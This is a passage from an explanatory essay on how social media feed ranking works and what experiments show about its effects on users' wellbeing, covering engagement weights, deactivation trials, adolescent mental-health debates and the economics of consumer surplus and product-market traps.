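Adverts earn money only while people are looking at the screen, so platforms put great effort into choosing the posts that surround them. A ranking model is software that scores each post by how a user is likely to react and puts the highest scores at the top. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

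score = (weight of reaction 1 × its probability) + (weight of reaction 2 × its probability) + …

The company predicts the probabilities from behavioural data and chooses the weights, which set how much each reaction counts. According to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), in April 2023 Twitter, now X, predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including replying, retweeting, watching a video and lingering on the tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

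A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose the software must choose between a photograph of a lake and a complaint about parking charges, and predicts the same user's reactions as follows:

| Post | Like | Reshare | Comment | Score if every reaction counts 1 | Score if like = 1, reshare = 5, comment = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| Parking | 5% | 3% | 6% | 0.14 | 2.00 |

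With equal weights, the lake comes first, since 0.20 + 0.01 + 0.02 is more than 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.06. With the second set, the parking complaint gets 0.05 from likes, 0.15 from reshares and 1.80 from comments, and easily beats the lake, though the user's tastes haven't changed. Neither score includes whether the user will be glad to have seen the post. Some platforms add a term for this by asking a few people whether a post interested them and predicting how everyone else would have answered.

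The second set of weights comes from Facebook. In January 2018 the company announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly among friends and family, over posts from publishers and brands. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing internal documents, that Facebook scored these interactions by giving one point for a like, five for a reshare without added text and thirty for a substantial comment.

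Zuckerberg warned that the change would probably reduce the time people spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement (Fortune, 2018). The company said an earlier decision to show fewer viral videos had cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. Facebook was therefore not only trying to maximise short-term use.

Facebook had not put users ahead of yield. Zuckerberg also argued that people put up with adverts to see things they care about, so an hour of conversation might earn more than an hour of passing videos. According to the *Journal*, comments and reshares had been falling during 2017, and some staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. Facebook's own researchers later warned that the new weights favoured angry and divisive posts, an effect the company had not publicised but one that the parking complaint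 suggests.

Companies change these systems frequently. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists 399 policy announcements by Facebook and its parent company between 2016 and 2025, about one every nine days. Any finding about "the algorithm" therefore applies to one version of it, which the company may have replaced by the time the research is published.

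### Autoplay, notifications and testing

Ranking decides what users see next, and other features make them more likely to continue. With autoplay, the next video starts unless the user stops it. Infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might have stopped. Notifications reach people who have already left. All three can be useful, for instance when a notification is a message from a friend, but they also make it easier to continue than to stop.

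Researchers have trouble separating the effects of features such as autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll from those of ranking, because users encounter them together. *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making* describes a 14-day experiment in which Chinese undergraduates were asked to keep using their normal apps but switch from personalised feeds to chronological, subscription-based or friend-based ones. The paper points out that these features are part of the setting in which people see personalised feeds, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of ranking.

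The companies themselves can separate them through A/B testing. They show different versions of the app to two random groups of users, then compare how much each group uses it and how many come back. With so many users, they can detect very small differences. In July 2026, Li gave the example of Meta's largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels, its short videos. The change used more of each person's history and raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15 per cent. Instagram has 2 billion daily users, so even if each opened the app only once a day, that would mean 3 million more sessions every day.

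A company that runs thousands of tests and keeps the winning version each time can end up with a product that is very good at holding attention, even though no one designed it that way. McInerney said much the same of the modern chicken. The result depends on what the company measures. If the tests count sessions and minutes, a user's regret the next morning affects the outcome only if it makes that user come back less. Meta now lets AI agents do some of this work, including evaluating the quality of posts and testing changes to the ranking.

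### Does ranking give people what they want?

The largest public experiment on feed ranking took place during the 2020 American election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first for three months, while other participants kept the normal ranked feed. Meta's staff worked on the study, but the academics had the final say over what they published, and Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds.

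Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one cut the time people spent on the platforms by about a fifth. University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the project's own summary, compares both groups with the average American user. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time than that average, and those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more (1.37 divided by 1.73 is 0.79). Because the volunteers were heavier users than most, the effect on lighter users could be different.

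The evidence is mixed on whether the chronological feed was also better for people, as we would expect from the simplest livestock comparison. Uncivil posts fell by 43 per cent on Facebook, but posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8 per cent there and by 22.1 per cent on Instagram. (Both kinds were initially rare, each making up about 3 per cent of the Facebook feed.) Political posts also increased. Participants' political attitudes and knowledge hardly changed, although three months may be too short to alter long-held views.

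When people spend less time on a feed, they may have escaped something that was holding them against their better judgement, or the feed may have become worse. An expert quoted by Tech Policy Press takes the second view and argues that a chronological feed is a poor standard of comparison because the posts available to it make sense only in a world with ranking. Anyone who belongs to several busy groups would see every post from all of them, and the people who post most would take up most of the screen. The expert adds that users liked the content less.

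A related experiment in the same project removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Clicks and reactions fell, and the amount of content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6 per cent. But participants also knew less about the news, because reshares had brought them a good deal of reliable reporting. Reshares had raised engagement while also doing users some good, as on the rising part of McInerney's curve.

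In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them, and the researchers gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order, without adverts, and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

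Milli and colleagues found that people rated Twitter's ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets, a standard deviation being the typical spread of the ratings. For political tweets, people rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. If engagement were a good guide to what people want, they should have rated the ranked tweets much higher than the newest ones.

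Readers also judged the ranked tweets to be angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Reading them left people angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also a little happier. The researchers had correctly predicted that the ranked feed would make people happier, but they had also expected it to make people less angry. They reasoned that Twitter tested whether its ranking brought users back, and that good feelings would do this.

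In a further analysis, the researchers re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's survey answers and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's own. It was also less partisan, though mainly because people had rejected tweets from their political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Letting people choose their own tweets may therefore make their feeds more pleasant but expose them to fewer opposing views.

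The study has limits. It looked at each person's feed at one moment, its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and a feed chosen from twenty tweets may differ from one chosen from thousands. Survey answers can also mislead, since someone may say they want serious news and then enjoy the gossip. We also can't directly compare the Twitter ratings with the Facebook hours, because the platforms and years differ. Still, the ratings count strongly against treating extra minutes as proof that users are getting more of what they want. Users do spend more time and platforms do earn more revenue, but the benefit users report is close to zero overall and negative for politics.

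Platforms could use survey answers more than they do. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can increase the number of users who stay. But clicks are far more plentiful than survey answers, and engagement still dominates ranking. Meta has also introduced pages where people can describe in their own words what they want to see. It reports that more than 80 per cent of those who try the Facebook version keep using it, but has not said how many try it.

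### Is use still growing?

Meta is still adding users, but slowly. *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company's apps gained 40 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026 and that India is now its largest market. Annual growth fell from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 4 per cent in March 2026 and then to 3 per cent, where it has stayed. The total dipped slightly in early 2026, which Meta (2026) blamed on internet disruptions in Iran and restrictions on WhatsApp in Russia. Meta's apps reach 3.64 billion people a day, more than half the population outside China, so there are not many people left to sign up. In the United States and Canada, Facebook's daily users fell for the first time at the end of 2017, from 185 million to 184 million.

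Revenue is growing much faster than that. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) showed 14 per cent more adverts than a year earlier and charged 12 per cent more for each. Together, these increases would raise advertising revenue by about 28 per cent, which is almost exactly how much it grew. The number of users rose by only 3 per cent, so each user saw about 11 per cent more adverts. Meta attributes this both to longer use and to fitting more adverts into the same amount of use, but does not say how much each contributed. In the third quarter, the number of adverts grew by only 10 per cent while total revenue rose by 26 per cent, so higher prices must have accounted for more of the growth.

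It is harder to say whether people are spending more time on platforms. Meta reports that time on Instagram grew by more than 10 per cent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, and credits its recommendations for most of this. Time spent watching video on Facebook rose by 9 per cent worldwide and by over 10 per cent in the United States and Canada. But video is only part of Facebook, and some of the added minutes may have replaced time spent reading friends' posts or using rival apps.

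By contrast, the *Financial Times* analysis of GWI's surveys found that time on social media platforms as a whole peaked in rich countries in 2022 and had fallen by almost 10 per cent by the end of 2024. The decline was steepest among teenagers and people in their twenties, who had been the heaviest users, but use was still rising in North America. People estimate their own screen time badly, but unless they have become steadily worse at it, the trend should be more reliable than the level. Meta's measurements are more exact, though they cover one successful company and the figures it chose to give investors. Both sets of figures can be right if Instagram is growing at the expense of other apps, or if use has picked up again since 2024.

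The claim that platforms, like livestock keepers, raise total yield therefore holds for Meta's revenue and adverts per user, and for time spent on Instagram. It is doubtful for hours spent on social media in Europe and other rich regions outside North America. A platform can do without growth in hours for some time, because it can earn more from each hour by showing more adverts or by better predicting who will respond to them.

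## Does using these platforms make people worse off?

To investigate whether a platform makes users worse off, researchers can pay people to leave it, since longer hours and higher revenue don't measure wellbeing. In a deactivation experiment, they randomly choose which users will give up the platform for a few weeks, then compare their wellbeing with that of the other users. The random choice is essential because people who quit on their own may differ from those who stay. Some quit because they feel bad, and others because their lives have become busier and better.

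### The largest experiment

The largest deactivation experiment took place before the 2020 American presidential election, in the same joint project with Meta that tested chronological feeds. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone took part in a study about quitting. The experiment therefore compares five more weeks off the platform with five weeks of normal use.

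Most people kept to the agreement. During those five weeks, the long-term quitters used the platform on 15 to 20 per cent of days, against about 90 per cent for the others. After the election, both groups rated how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks, on a five-step scale from "never" to "all of the time". Leaving Facebook improved a combined index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041.

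These are small effects, as some other differences in the same paper show:

| Comparison | Size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Leaving Instagram | 0.041 |
| Leaving Facebook | 0.060 |
| Women's lower score than men's | 0.22 |
| Average benefit of psychological treatments and exercises, such as mindfulness | 0.27 |
| Rise in distress among Americans aged 18 to 24, 2008 to 2022 (a different index) | 0.37 |
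| Democrats' lower score than Republicans' | 0.48 |

A person with average mood would move from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Allcott and Gentzkow (2025), in *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, describe the effect as equivalent to about 4 per cent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

People who quit Facebook or Instagram mostly switched to other apps. Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that leaving Facebook cut their use of it by 37 minutes a day but their total time on apps by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps. The experiment therefore tests whether Instagram is worse than TikTok, YouTube and the other apps people use instead. In the livestock comparison, many of these users had only changed keeper, so the experiment may understate what they would gain by leaving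 all platforms.

### Was it luck, or the election?

The paper attracted criticism when a post about it went viral in 2025. Nicastro (2025), in *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health*, pointed out that the Instagram result is no longer significant once we allow for the study's 61 main outcomes, most of them political. At the usual threshold, about three of 61 tests would come out "significant" by luck even if the treatments did nothing. After the correction the researchers had planned for this, Facebook's effect was still clearly significant, but Instagram's was not.

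The correction is severe for a reader who cares only about mood, because it also accounts for political outcomes that reader would never have looked at. Without the correction, a difference as large as Instagram's would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time if leaving had no effect. The evidence that leaving has an effect is solid for Facebook and suggestive for Instagram.

Nicastro also quotes the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, who says that psychological effects need to reach 0.21 standard deviations to be told from noise, and 0.41 before people might notice them in their lives. Ferguson is probably right that few people would notice a change of 0.06. But his threshold for noise suits surveys better, where small differences between the kinds of people who do and don't use Facebook can look like effects of Facebook. Random assignment removes those differences on average, and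 with 17,802 people completing the Facebook study, the plausible range for the effect is about 0.03 to 0.09. A large sample doesn't correct for bias, though, and some people may have reported feeling better after quitting because they expected to.

The election limits these findings more seriously. People who kept using the platforms felt worse around election day than they had in September or did again in December, and quitting prevented more than half of that drop, so leaving Facebook may help people less when there is no election. But only about 6 per cent of what people viewed on Facebook in 2020 was political, and users who were more involved in politics did not benefit significantly more. An earlier trial of 1,661 Facebook users, by some of the same economists, also found that quitting made people happier, less anxious and less depressed, but it ran just before the 2018 midterm elections.

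The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 1% of them completed the study. The researchers weighted the answers so that the sample resembled the wider population of users, but they could not adjust for people's willingness to give up Facebook for $25 a week, because they had not measured it.

### Blocking the phone, and capping the hours

A broader restriction produced much larger effects. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 adults aged 18 to 74 to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks but still allowed calls and texts. Symptoms of depression fell by an effect size of 0.56, more than the average effect of antidepressants. Participants' attention improved by about as much as it typically declines over ten years of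 ageing. They also spent more time exercising, being in nature and meeting people in person, whereas most of the people who left Facebook or Instagram moved to other apps.

The effect sizes of 0.56 and 0.060 are on different scales, so they don't show that the phone is nine times worse than Facebook. The 0.56 was calculated by dividing the average change by the spread of individual changes, which is usually narrower than the spread across people used for the 0.060. If people's scores before and after the study correlated at 0.8, the 0.56 would become about 0.35 on the other scale. The comparison with antidepressants also favors the phone study, because drug trials usually give the control group a placebo, so both groups can hope to improve, whereas Castelo's participants knew that the study was about smartphone use.

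Many participants also found the block too hard. Only 57 per cent installed the app and a quarter lasted the full two weeks, according to the McCombs School of Business's *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. Pamela Ferdinand notes that people who kept the block on for at least ten days had started with better mental health and attention than the others. Because the app blocked email, news and maps as well as social media, we cannot tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from avoiding platforms.

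In 2026 Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University published four experiments with more than 870 young adults and found no benefit from limiting social media. In the first three, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, the researchers asked some participants to spend no more than 30 minutes a day on their top three social apps for three weeks. Their mood, loneliness, anxiety and depression did not improve compared with those of participants who used social media as usual. The researchers registered their plans in advance and checked use with screenshots from participants' iPhones, which makes the result more credible than one that relies on memory.

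The screenshots also showed that participants, who had been averaging nearly three hours a day on social media, cut back by only about 12 to 29 minutes. Of 346 people with a limit, only 10 per cent stayed under 30 minutes for even one week, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need* (2026). In the fourth experiment, which allowed an hour a day, more than half exceeded the limit on every one of the 21 days. The trials are good evidence that telling young adults to use social media less does not help them, but they provide little evidence about the effects of using it much less.

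The experiments that first made time limits look promising, by Melissa Hunt and colleagues in 2018 and 2021, involved students who initially used social media for only about an hour a day. A 30-minute cap required them to halve their use, while a similar cap required Bradley's participants to give up most of theirs.

Reviews that pool such trials also disagree. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, a meta-analysis from October 2025, reaches the conclusion in its title. Another 2025 meta-analysis, of 32 trials, found a modest average gain in wellbeing that varied with what the trials measured. Other reviews put the overall effect near zero, as Dolan reports. Allcott and colleagues pooled seven earlier trials in which people gave up a platform completely for at least a week, and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, almost twice their own Facebook estimate.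 The results ranged from 0.02 in a trial with 151 people to 0.47 in one with 140.

Part of the disagreement comes from combining different treatments. Giving up Facebook for a month, cutting Instagram to half an hour and avoiding all social media for a week may well have different effects. Results from small trials are also erratic, and journals tend to prefer the striking ones, which would make the average too high. Researchers wrote their analysis plans beforehand in only two of the seven earlier trials. More trials of the same kind won't remove the problem of expectations, because people always know whether they have quit.

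### Meta's unpublished study

Expectations are also central to a dispute over research that Meta did not publish. *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (Insurance Journal, 2025) describes a November 2025 court filing by Motley Rice, a law firm acting for plaintiffs suing social media companies. The firm alleges that in an internal Meta study called Project Mercury, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. It also alleges that Meta then ended the project and later told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

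The filing also quotes an employee who wrote, with an unhappy face, that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried that staying silent would resemble tobacco companies' behaviour when they learned that cigarettes were harmful, according to Carrier Management (2025).

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the study's method was flawed. He described it as a pilot designed to test whether researchers could get around people's expectations about quitting. "Unfortunately, they did not," he wrote in a statement that Legal Reader reproduces, and he said Meta stopped the study for this reason. On his account, participants who believed Facebook was bad for them reported feeling better without it, regardless of its actual effect on them. Fast Company reports that some staff rejected this explanation at the time.

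Stone's objection is reasonable, but it applies to almost every trial of quitting and does not show that Facebook is harmless. Nor does it explain why Meta could not have published the results with a warning about their weakness. Allcott and colleagues later found an effect in the same direction, in a study that several Meta employees co-wrote and that at least had both groups begin by quitting. The pilot therefore now adds little to what we know about users' moods. It is more relevant to the charge that the keeper ignores welfare, though the evidence on that charge consists of messages that the plaintiffs' lawyers selected. Juries in California and New Mexico have since found Meta liable for harming children, according to Common Sense Media's *Statement on Meta’s Reaction to Recent Lawsuits* (2026), but the verdicts do not establish how much Facebook affects an average user.

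### The dispute in the World Happiness Report

The fiercest argument is about teenagers, whom the largest trials left out. The editors of the 2026 World Happiness Report, an annual survey of wellbeing research, asked the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch, two leading critics of social media, to set out their case, then invited other researchers to add to it. Haidt and Rausch separate two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether social media are reasonably safe for children and adolescents. The second is whether the spread of these platforms in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness among young people in many Western countries.

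Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, answer no to the first and yes to the second, using seven lines of evidence:

1. surveys of young people
2. surveys of parents, teachers and clinicians
3. documents from inside the companies
4. studies that compare heavy and light users at one time
5. studies that follow the same people over time
6. experiments in which people reduce their use
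7. natural experiments, in which a platform or faster internet reaches some places before others

They describe the evidence as overwhelming for direct harms, such as cyberbullying and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), and as compelling for indirect harms, such as depression.

Direct harms are the strongest part of the safety case against these platforms. If someone blackmails a boy with his own photographs, the boy has suffered badly, and we don't need a correlation to show that. But we can't tell from a count of victims how many of these crimes would happen anyway through other services, so we also need some estimate of that.

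For depression, the fourth and fifth lines of evidence have a weakness that Ferguson and other sceptics usually raise, which is that unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones. Allcott and colleagues tested how serious this kind of problem is by using their own data to calculate what the usual non-experimental methods would have found, then comparing the answers with their experimental results. Comparisons between people and comparisons of the same person over time both gave misleading results, sometimes in the wrong direction. This weakens both Haidt and Rausch's case and the sceptics' reply. Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, argues that time on social media predicts almost nothing about young people's mental health once researchers control for personality, family and school, but such methods can miss real harm as well as find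 harm that isn't there.

The report's largest dataset on teenagers has the same limit. In the 2022 round of PISA, its international study of schoolchildren, the OECD asked more than 270,000 pupils aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries about their life satisfaction and their hours on social media. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), in *World Happiness Report 2026*, compare pupils who spent over seven hours a day with those who spent less than one. Among girls in Western Europe, the heavy users' life satisfaction was almost a point lower out of 10, nearly twice the gap for girls elsewhere. Among boys, the gap was almost half a point in Western Europe and practically zero elsewhere. PISA has no life satisfaction data for the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, where young people's happiness has fallen most.

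Teenagers who used social media for less than an hour a day reported higher wellbeing than both heavier users and those who used none. If the hours caused the difference, a little use would do people good and a lot would harm them, much as in McInerney's curve. Jan-Emmanuel De Neve, one of the editors, takes roughly this view in the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), suggesting that people who deliberately stay off social media are missing some positive effects. But a 15-year-old with no social media in 2022 was unusual, and may have had strict parents, little money or few friends to message, any of which could lower life satisfaction.

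The type of platform also seems to matter. In Latin America, people who used platforms built mainly for keeping in touch were happier, while heavy use of platforms with algorithmic feeds was associated with lower happiness. Researchers in the Middle East and North Africa found the most problems on visual platforms where people mostly watch others, often influencers. This partly fits the livestock comparison, because the feeds that companies tune most closely for engagement are associated with worse outcomes. But the same pattern could appear if lonely people were more likely to watch strangers and people with many friends were more likely to send messages.

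To answer the second question, about the historical decline, Haidt and Rausch have to explain why young people became less happy in only some of the regions where social media are popular. The report's chapter on international evidence finds stronger links between use and unhappiness where happiness fell, but not strong enough to account for the size of the fall. For girls in Britain and Ireland, going from a low to a high sense of belonging at school is associated with four times the gain in life satisfaction of going from high to low social media use. The editors nevertheless conclude that heavy use is an important part of the explanation for the fall, especially in some countries. Their evidence supports the view that heavy use contributed, but the chapter gives little reason to think it was the main cause.

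Expert bodies have not settled the question. Another chapter examined three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health, and found that they cited similar kinds of research but shared fewer than 1 per cent of their sources. They also differed in how accurately they cited studies and how firmly they stated conclusions.

### What a small average can hide

An average gain of 0.06 standard deviations from leaving Facebook might mean that everyone feels very slightly better. It could also mean that 6 per cent of users improved by a full standard deviation, which is a large change, and the rest did not change. Or 12 per cent might have improved by that much while 6 per cent got worse by the same amount, perhaps because Facebook was their main contact with family. The average is the same in all three cases, but they call for very different responses.

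Allcott and colleagues looked for groups who gained more. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations after leaving Instagram, while the effect in every other group was less than half as large and might have been zero. Leaving Facebook mainly benefited people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and dividing a sample in several ways will often make one group stand out by luck. Still, concern about young women on Instagram was widespread before the study, so they were an obvious group to examine.

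The study found no significant difference between heavier and lighter users, or between people who began it in better and worse moods. But it only compared the upper half of users with the lower half. If the harm fell on the most troubled 3 per cent, that comparison would largely hide it.

The PISA data give a clearer example of a misleading average. The heaviest users were more likely than light users to rate their lives a perfect 10, but also more likely to give a score between 0 and 4. This pattern was especially strong among boys, whose average score outside Western Europe hardly changed with use. A separate study of 43 countries in the same report found that compulsive or "problematic" use was associated with lower wellbeing everywhere, and more strongly among teenagers from poorer families.

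Short trials often hint at such variety too. One of the researchers behind a 2025 trial, in which volunteers took a one-week break, said "the variance was just so tremendous", according to Powers Health's *One week less on social media linked to better mental health* (2025). But people's moods change a good deal from week to week anyway, so without a randomly chosen comparison group we cannot tell how much of the variation came from the break.

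### Effects on whole groups

Deactivation experiments can also understate harm, because they remove one person from a platform while that person's friends remain. Suppose a girl would rate her life 7 out of 10 if nobody in her class had a certain app. Everyone joins, and her rating falls to 6.5 because she sleeps less and her friends look at their phones when they meet. If she alone quits, she sleeps better, but her friends are still distracted and she misses the group chat, so her rating rises only to 6.6. An experiment would measure a harm of 0.1, although the whole class's use of the app had lowered her rating by 0.5. If she missed the chat badly enough to rate her life 6.3 after quitting, the app would even appear to be good for her.

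Group effects can also be good. A person who has left Facebook may still go to a party that friends organised there, in which case an experiment would miss part of Facebook's benefit.

To measure these effects, researchers need a whole community to gain or lose a platform at once. This happened in 2004 and 2005, when Facebook opened to American colleges one after another. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' mental health at colleges that already had Facebook with that at colleges still waiting for it. They estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues note that this is about 40 per cent larger than the benefit of leaving Facebook in 2020. Harmful group effects would produce a difference in this direction, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence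 for them. In 2004, for example, Facebook had no news feed, less than a hundredth of its later users and almost no users who weren't students.

Another study, by Helliwell and colleagues, uses local internet speed to estimate how internet use affected wellbeing in 30 European countries between 2016 and 2024. It assumes that faster connections lead people to spend more time online for reasons unrelated to their mood. They report strongly negative effects for Generation Z, effects near zero for Generation X and slightly positive ones for baby boomers. Internet use appeared beneficial when few people of the same age and background used social media, and increasingly harmful as more of them did. This matches the example of the school class, although the study measures internet use in general. The method also fails if places with fast connections differ in other ways that affect the young, such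 as housing costs.

### Adults, teenagers and heavy users

For adults, the experiments support a modest version of the critics' third claim. Facebook seems to have made its American users slightly less happy in the autumn of 2020 than they would have been doing other things, and Instagram may have done the same. This harm is far smaller than that suffered by a lame dairy cow. The finding is still hard to reconcile with the idea that people gain a great deal of happiness from their time on these platforms, since a service that took up 51 minutes of a user's day might be expected to improve their mood more than its substitutes would.

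Direct harms to teenagers are good reason to protect them now, though the average effect on their mood remains uncertain. In 2026 the British government tried to learn more by asking families to restrict social media for a month. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* describes interviews with 309 young people aged 13 to 17 and their parents. Many reported better sleep, concentration and family life, but some who removed the apps felt cut off from friends who still had them. The pilot cannot show what caused these changes, because the researchers grouped families partly by preference and relied on what they reported. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, says in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new policies announced on social media curfews* that the families who volunteer for such a study are those keenest to cut back. A randomised trial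 led by the research programme Born in Bradford is restricting social media for entire school classes, and should come much closer to measuring what happens when friends leave together.

Heavy users have the worst wellbeing, but it is least clear in their case how much the platforms contribute. In a trial of young adults who already had symptoms of depression and anxiety, a limit of one hour a day reduced loneliness (Dolan, *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness*, 2026). A larger study, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in November 2026, followed 2,358 Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media several times a day and had all four of depression, anxiety, distress and sleep problems. After two years, 57 per cent of those who cut back to once a day or less no longer had all four problems, against 49 per cent of those who kept up their heavy use (Psychiatric News, *Reduced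 Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults*, 2026). Nobody assigned them to cut back, and some may have done so because they were already recovering. Even if cutting back caused the whole difference, it helped about 8 in every 100 of these users lose at least one of the four problems.

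## Why do people keep using platforms they wish did not exist?

Defenders of platforms respond to the experiments on mood by arguing that nobody forces an adult to open Instagram, and that people who are offered money to stop usually ask for a lot. If they would rather have the app than the money, the argument goes, it must benefit them in some way that a mood questionnaire doesn't measure.

Economists measure this benefit as consumer surplus, the most a person would pay for something minus what they do pay. Someone who would have paid $100 for shoes and gets them for $70 gains $30. For a free service, researchers usually ask how much people would have to be paid to give it up. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) offered American Facebook users between $1 and $1,000 to leave for a month, and carried out one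 in every 200 choices. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, though the samples were too small to show that the value had fallen.

They also asked a wider sample about whole types of service, without real payments. In 2017 the median respondent wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 to go without email and $3,648 to go without online maps, but only $322 to go without any social media. That is less than the $456 a year for Facebook alone, at $38 a month. The two surveys asked different people in different ways, but the mismatch is a reason to treat all such figures as rough.

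Newer estimates are higher. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 19,923 American users of four platforms and found average values from $78 a month for X to $101 for Facebook. The Facebook figure comes to about $1,200 a year per user, while Meta's total revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 was about $67 per daily user worldwide. Americans bring in more than that average, but on these numbers they probably still gain more than Meta earns from them, which would be unusual in livestock farming.

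*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) used this method to value AI chatbots, and noted that its estimates leave out "digital addiction" and effects on other people. Both omissions matter a good deal for social media.

### What people demand and what they would pay

In experiments, people often demand about twice as much to give up a coffee mug as they would pay to buy it. In Sunstein's national survey, the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the platform but demanded $99, about twenty times as much, to stop. The gaps for eight other platforms were also very large.

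Sunstein suggests that some people treat social media as a "wasting time good", something they willingly use but consider worthless on reflection. But he doesn't fully trust the prices people give for keeping or leaving Facebook. People who have always had it for free may say they would pay only $5 to keep it because the idea of a fee makes them indignant. And when they say how much they would have to be paid to leave, they may not think about what else they could do with the money.

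He also returns to the 2018 trial in which people felt better after four weeks without Facebook. Before the trial, the median participant wanted $100 to leave for a month. Afterwards, those who had left still wanted about $86 to stay away for another month. They may have stuck close to their first answer, or never connected their better mood with quitting. They may also value things that mood scales miss, such as following the news or keeping up with relatives. If so, the defenders have a point, because a person can reasonably accept being slightly less cheerful in exchange for those things. But participants may also have wanted that much because their friends were all still on Facebook.

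### The product market trap

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studies product market traps, in which people use a product because others do, though they would prefer that it did not exist. Sunstein compares such a market to a party. Someone who isn't addicted to parties might still go because staying at home would offend the host, or because their friends would grow closer without them, and yet be relieved if the host cancelled.

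The usual measure of consumer surplus compares going to the party with staying at home while everyone else goes. To see what this leaves out, set the value of a world without the product at zero. Let u(1, X) be the value to a person of using the product when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) the value of not using it. For a free product:

usual consumer surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of the product's existence = u(1, X)

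The surplus, u(1, X) − u(0, X), equals u(1, X) if people who don't use the product lose nothing when others do, because u(0, X) is then zero. If being left out hurts, u(0, X) is negative, and subtracting it makes the surplus look larger. A person is in the trap when u(1, X) is below zero but u(0, X) is even lower.

Use of a platform can grow even while most of its users end up worse off. Suppose an app arrives at a college with 100 students, and being left out costs a student $1 for every other student who uses it. Thirty students like the app and join at once. Another thirty mildly dislike it, but using it costs them only $10 in wasted time, while staying out now costs $30, so they join too. The last forty strongly dislike it and would lose $50 by using it, but with sixty students on the app, staying out costs them $60, so they join as well.

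| Students | Using the app, compared with no app | Being the only one without it | Payment needed to leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 who like it | +$20 | −$99 | $119 |
| 30 who mildly dislike it | −$10 | −$99 | $89 |
| 40 who strongly dislike it | −$50 | −$99 | $49 |

All 100 students now use the app, and 70 of them are worse off than before it arrived. Together the students have lost $1,700, but a researcher who asked each of them how much they would have to be paid to quit while the others stayed would report a surplus of $8,200.

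### Three offers to students

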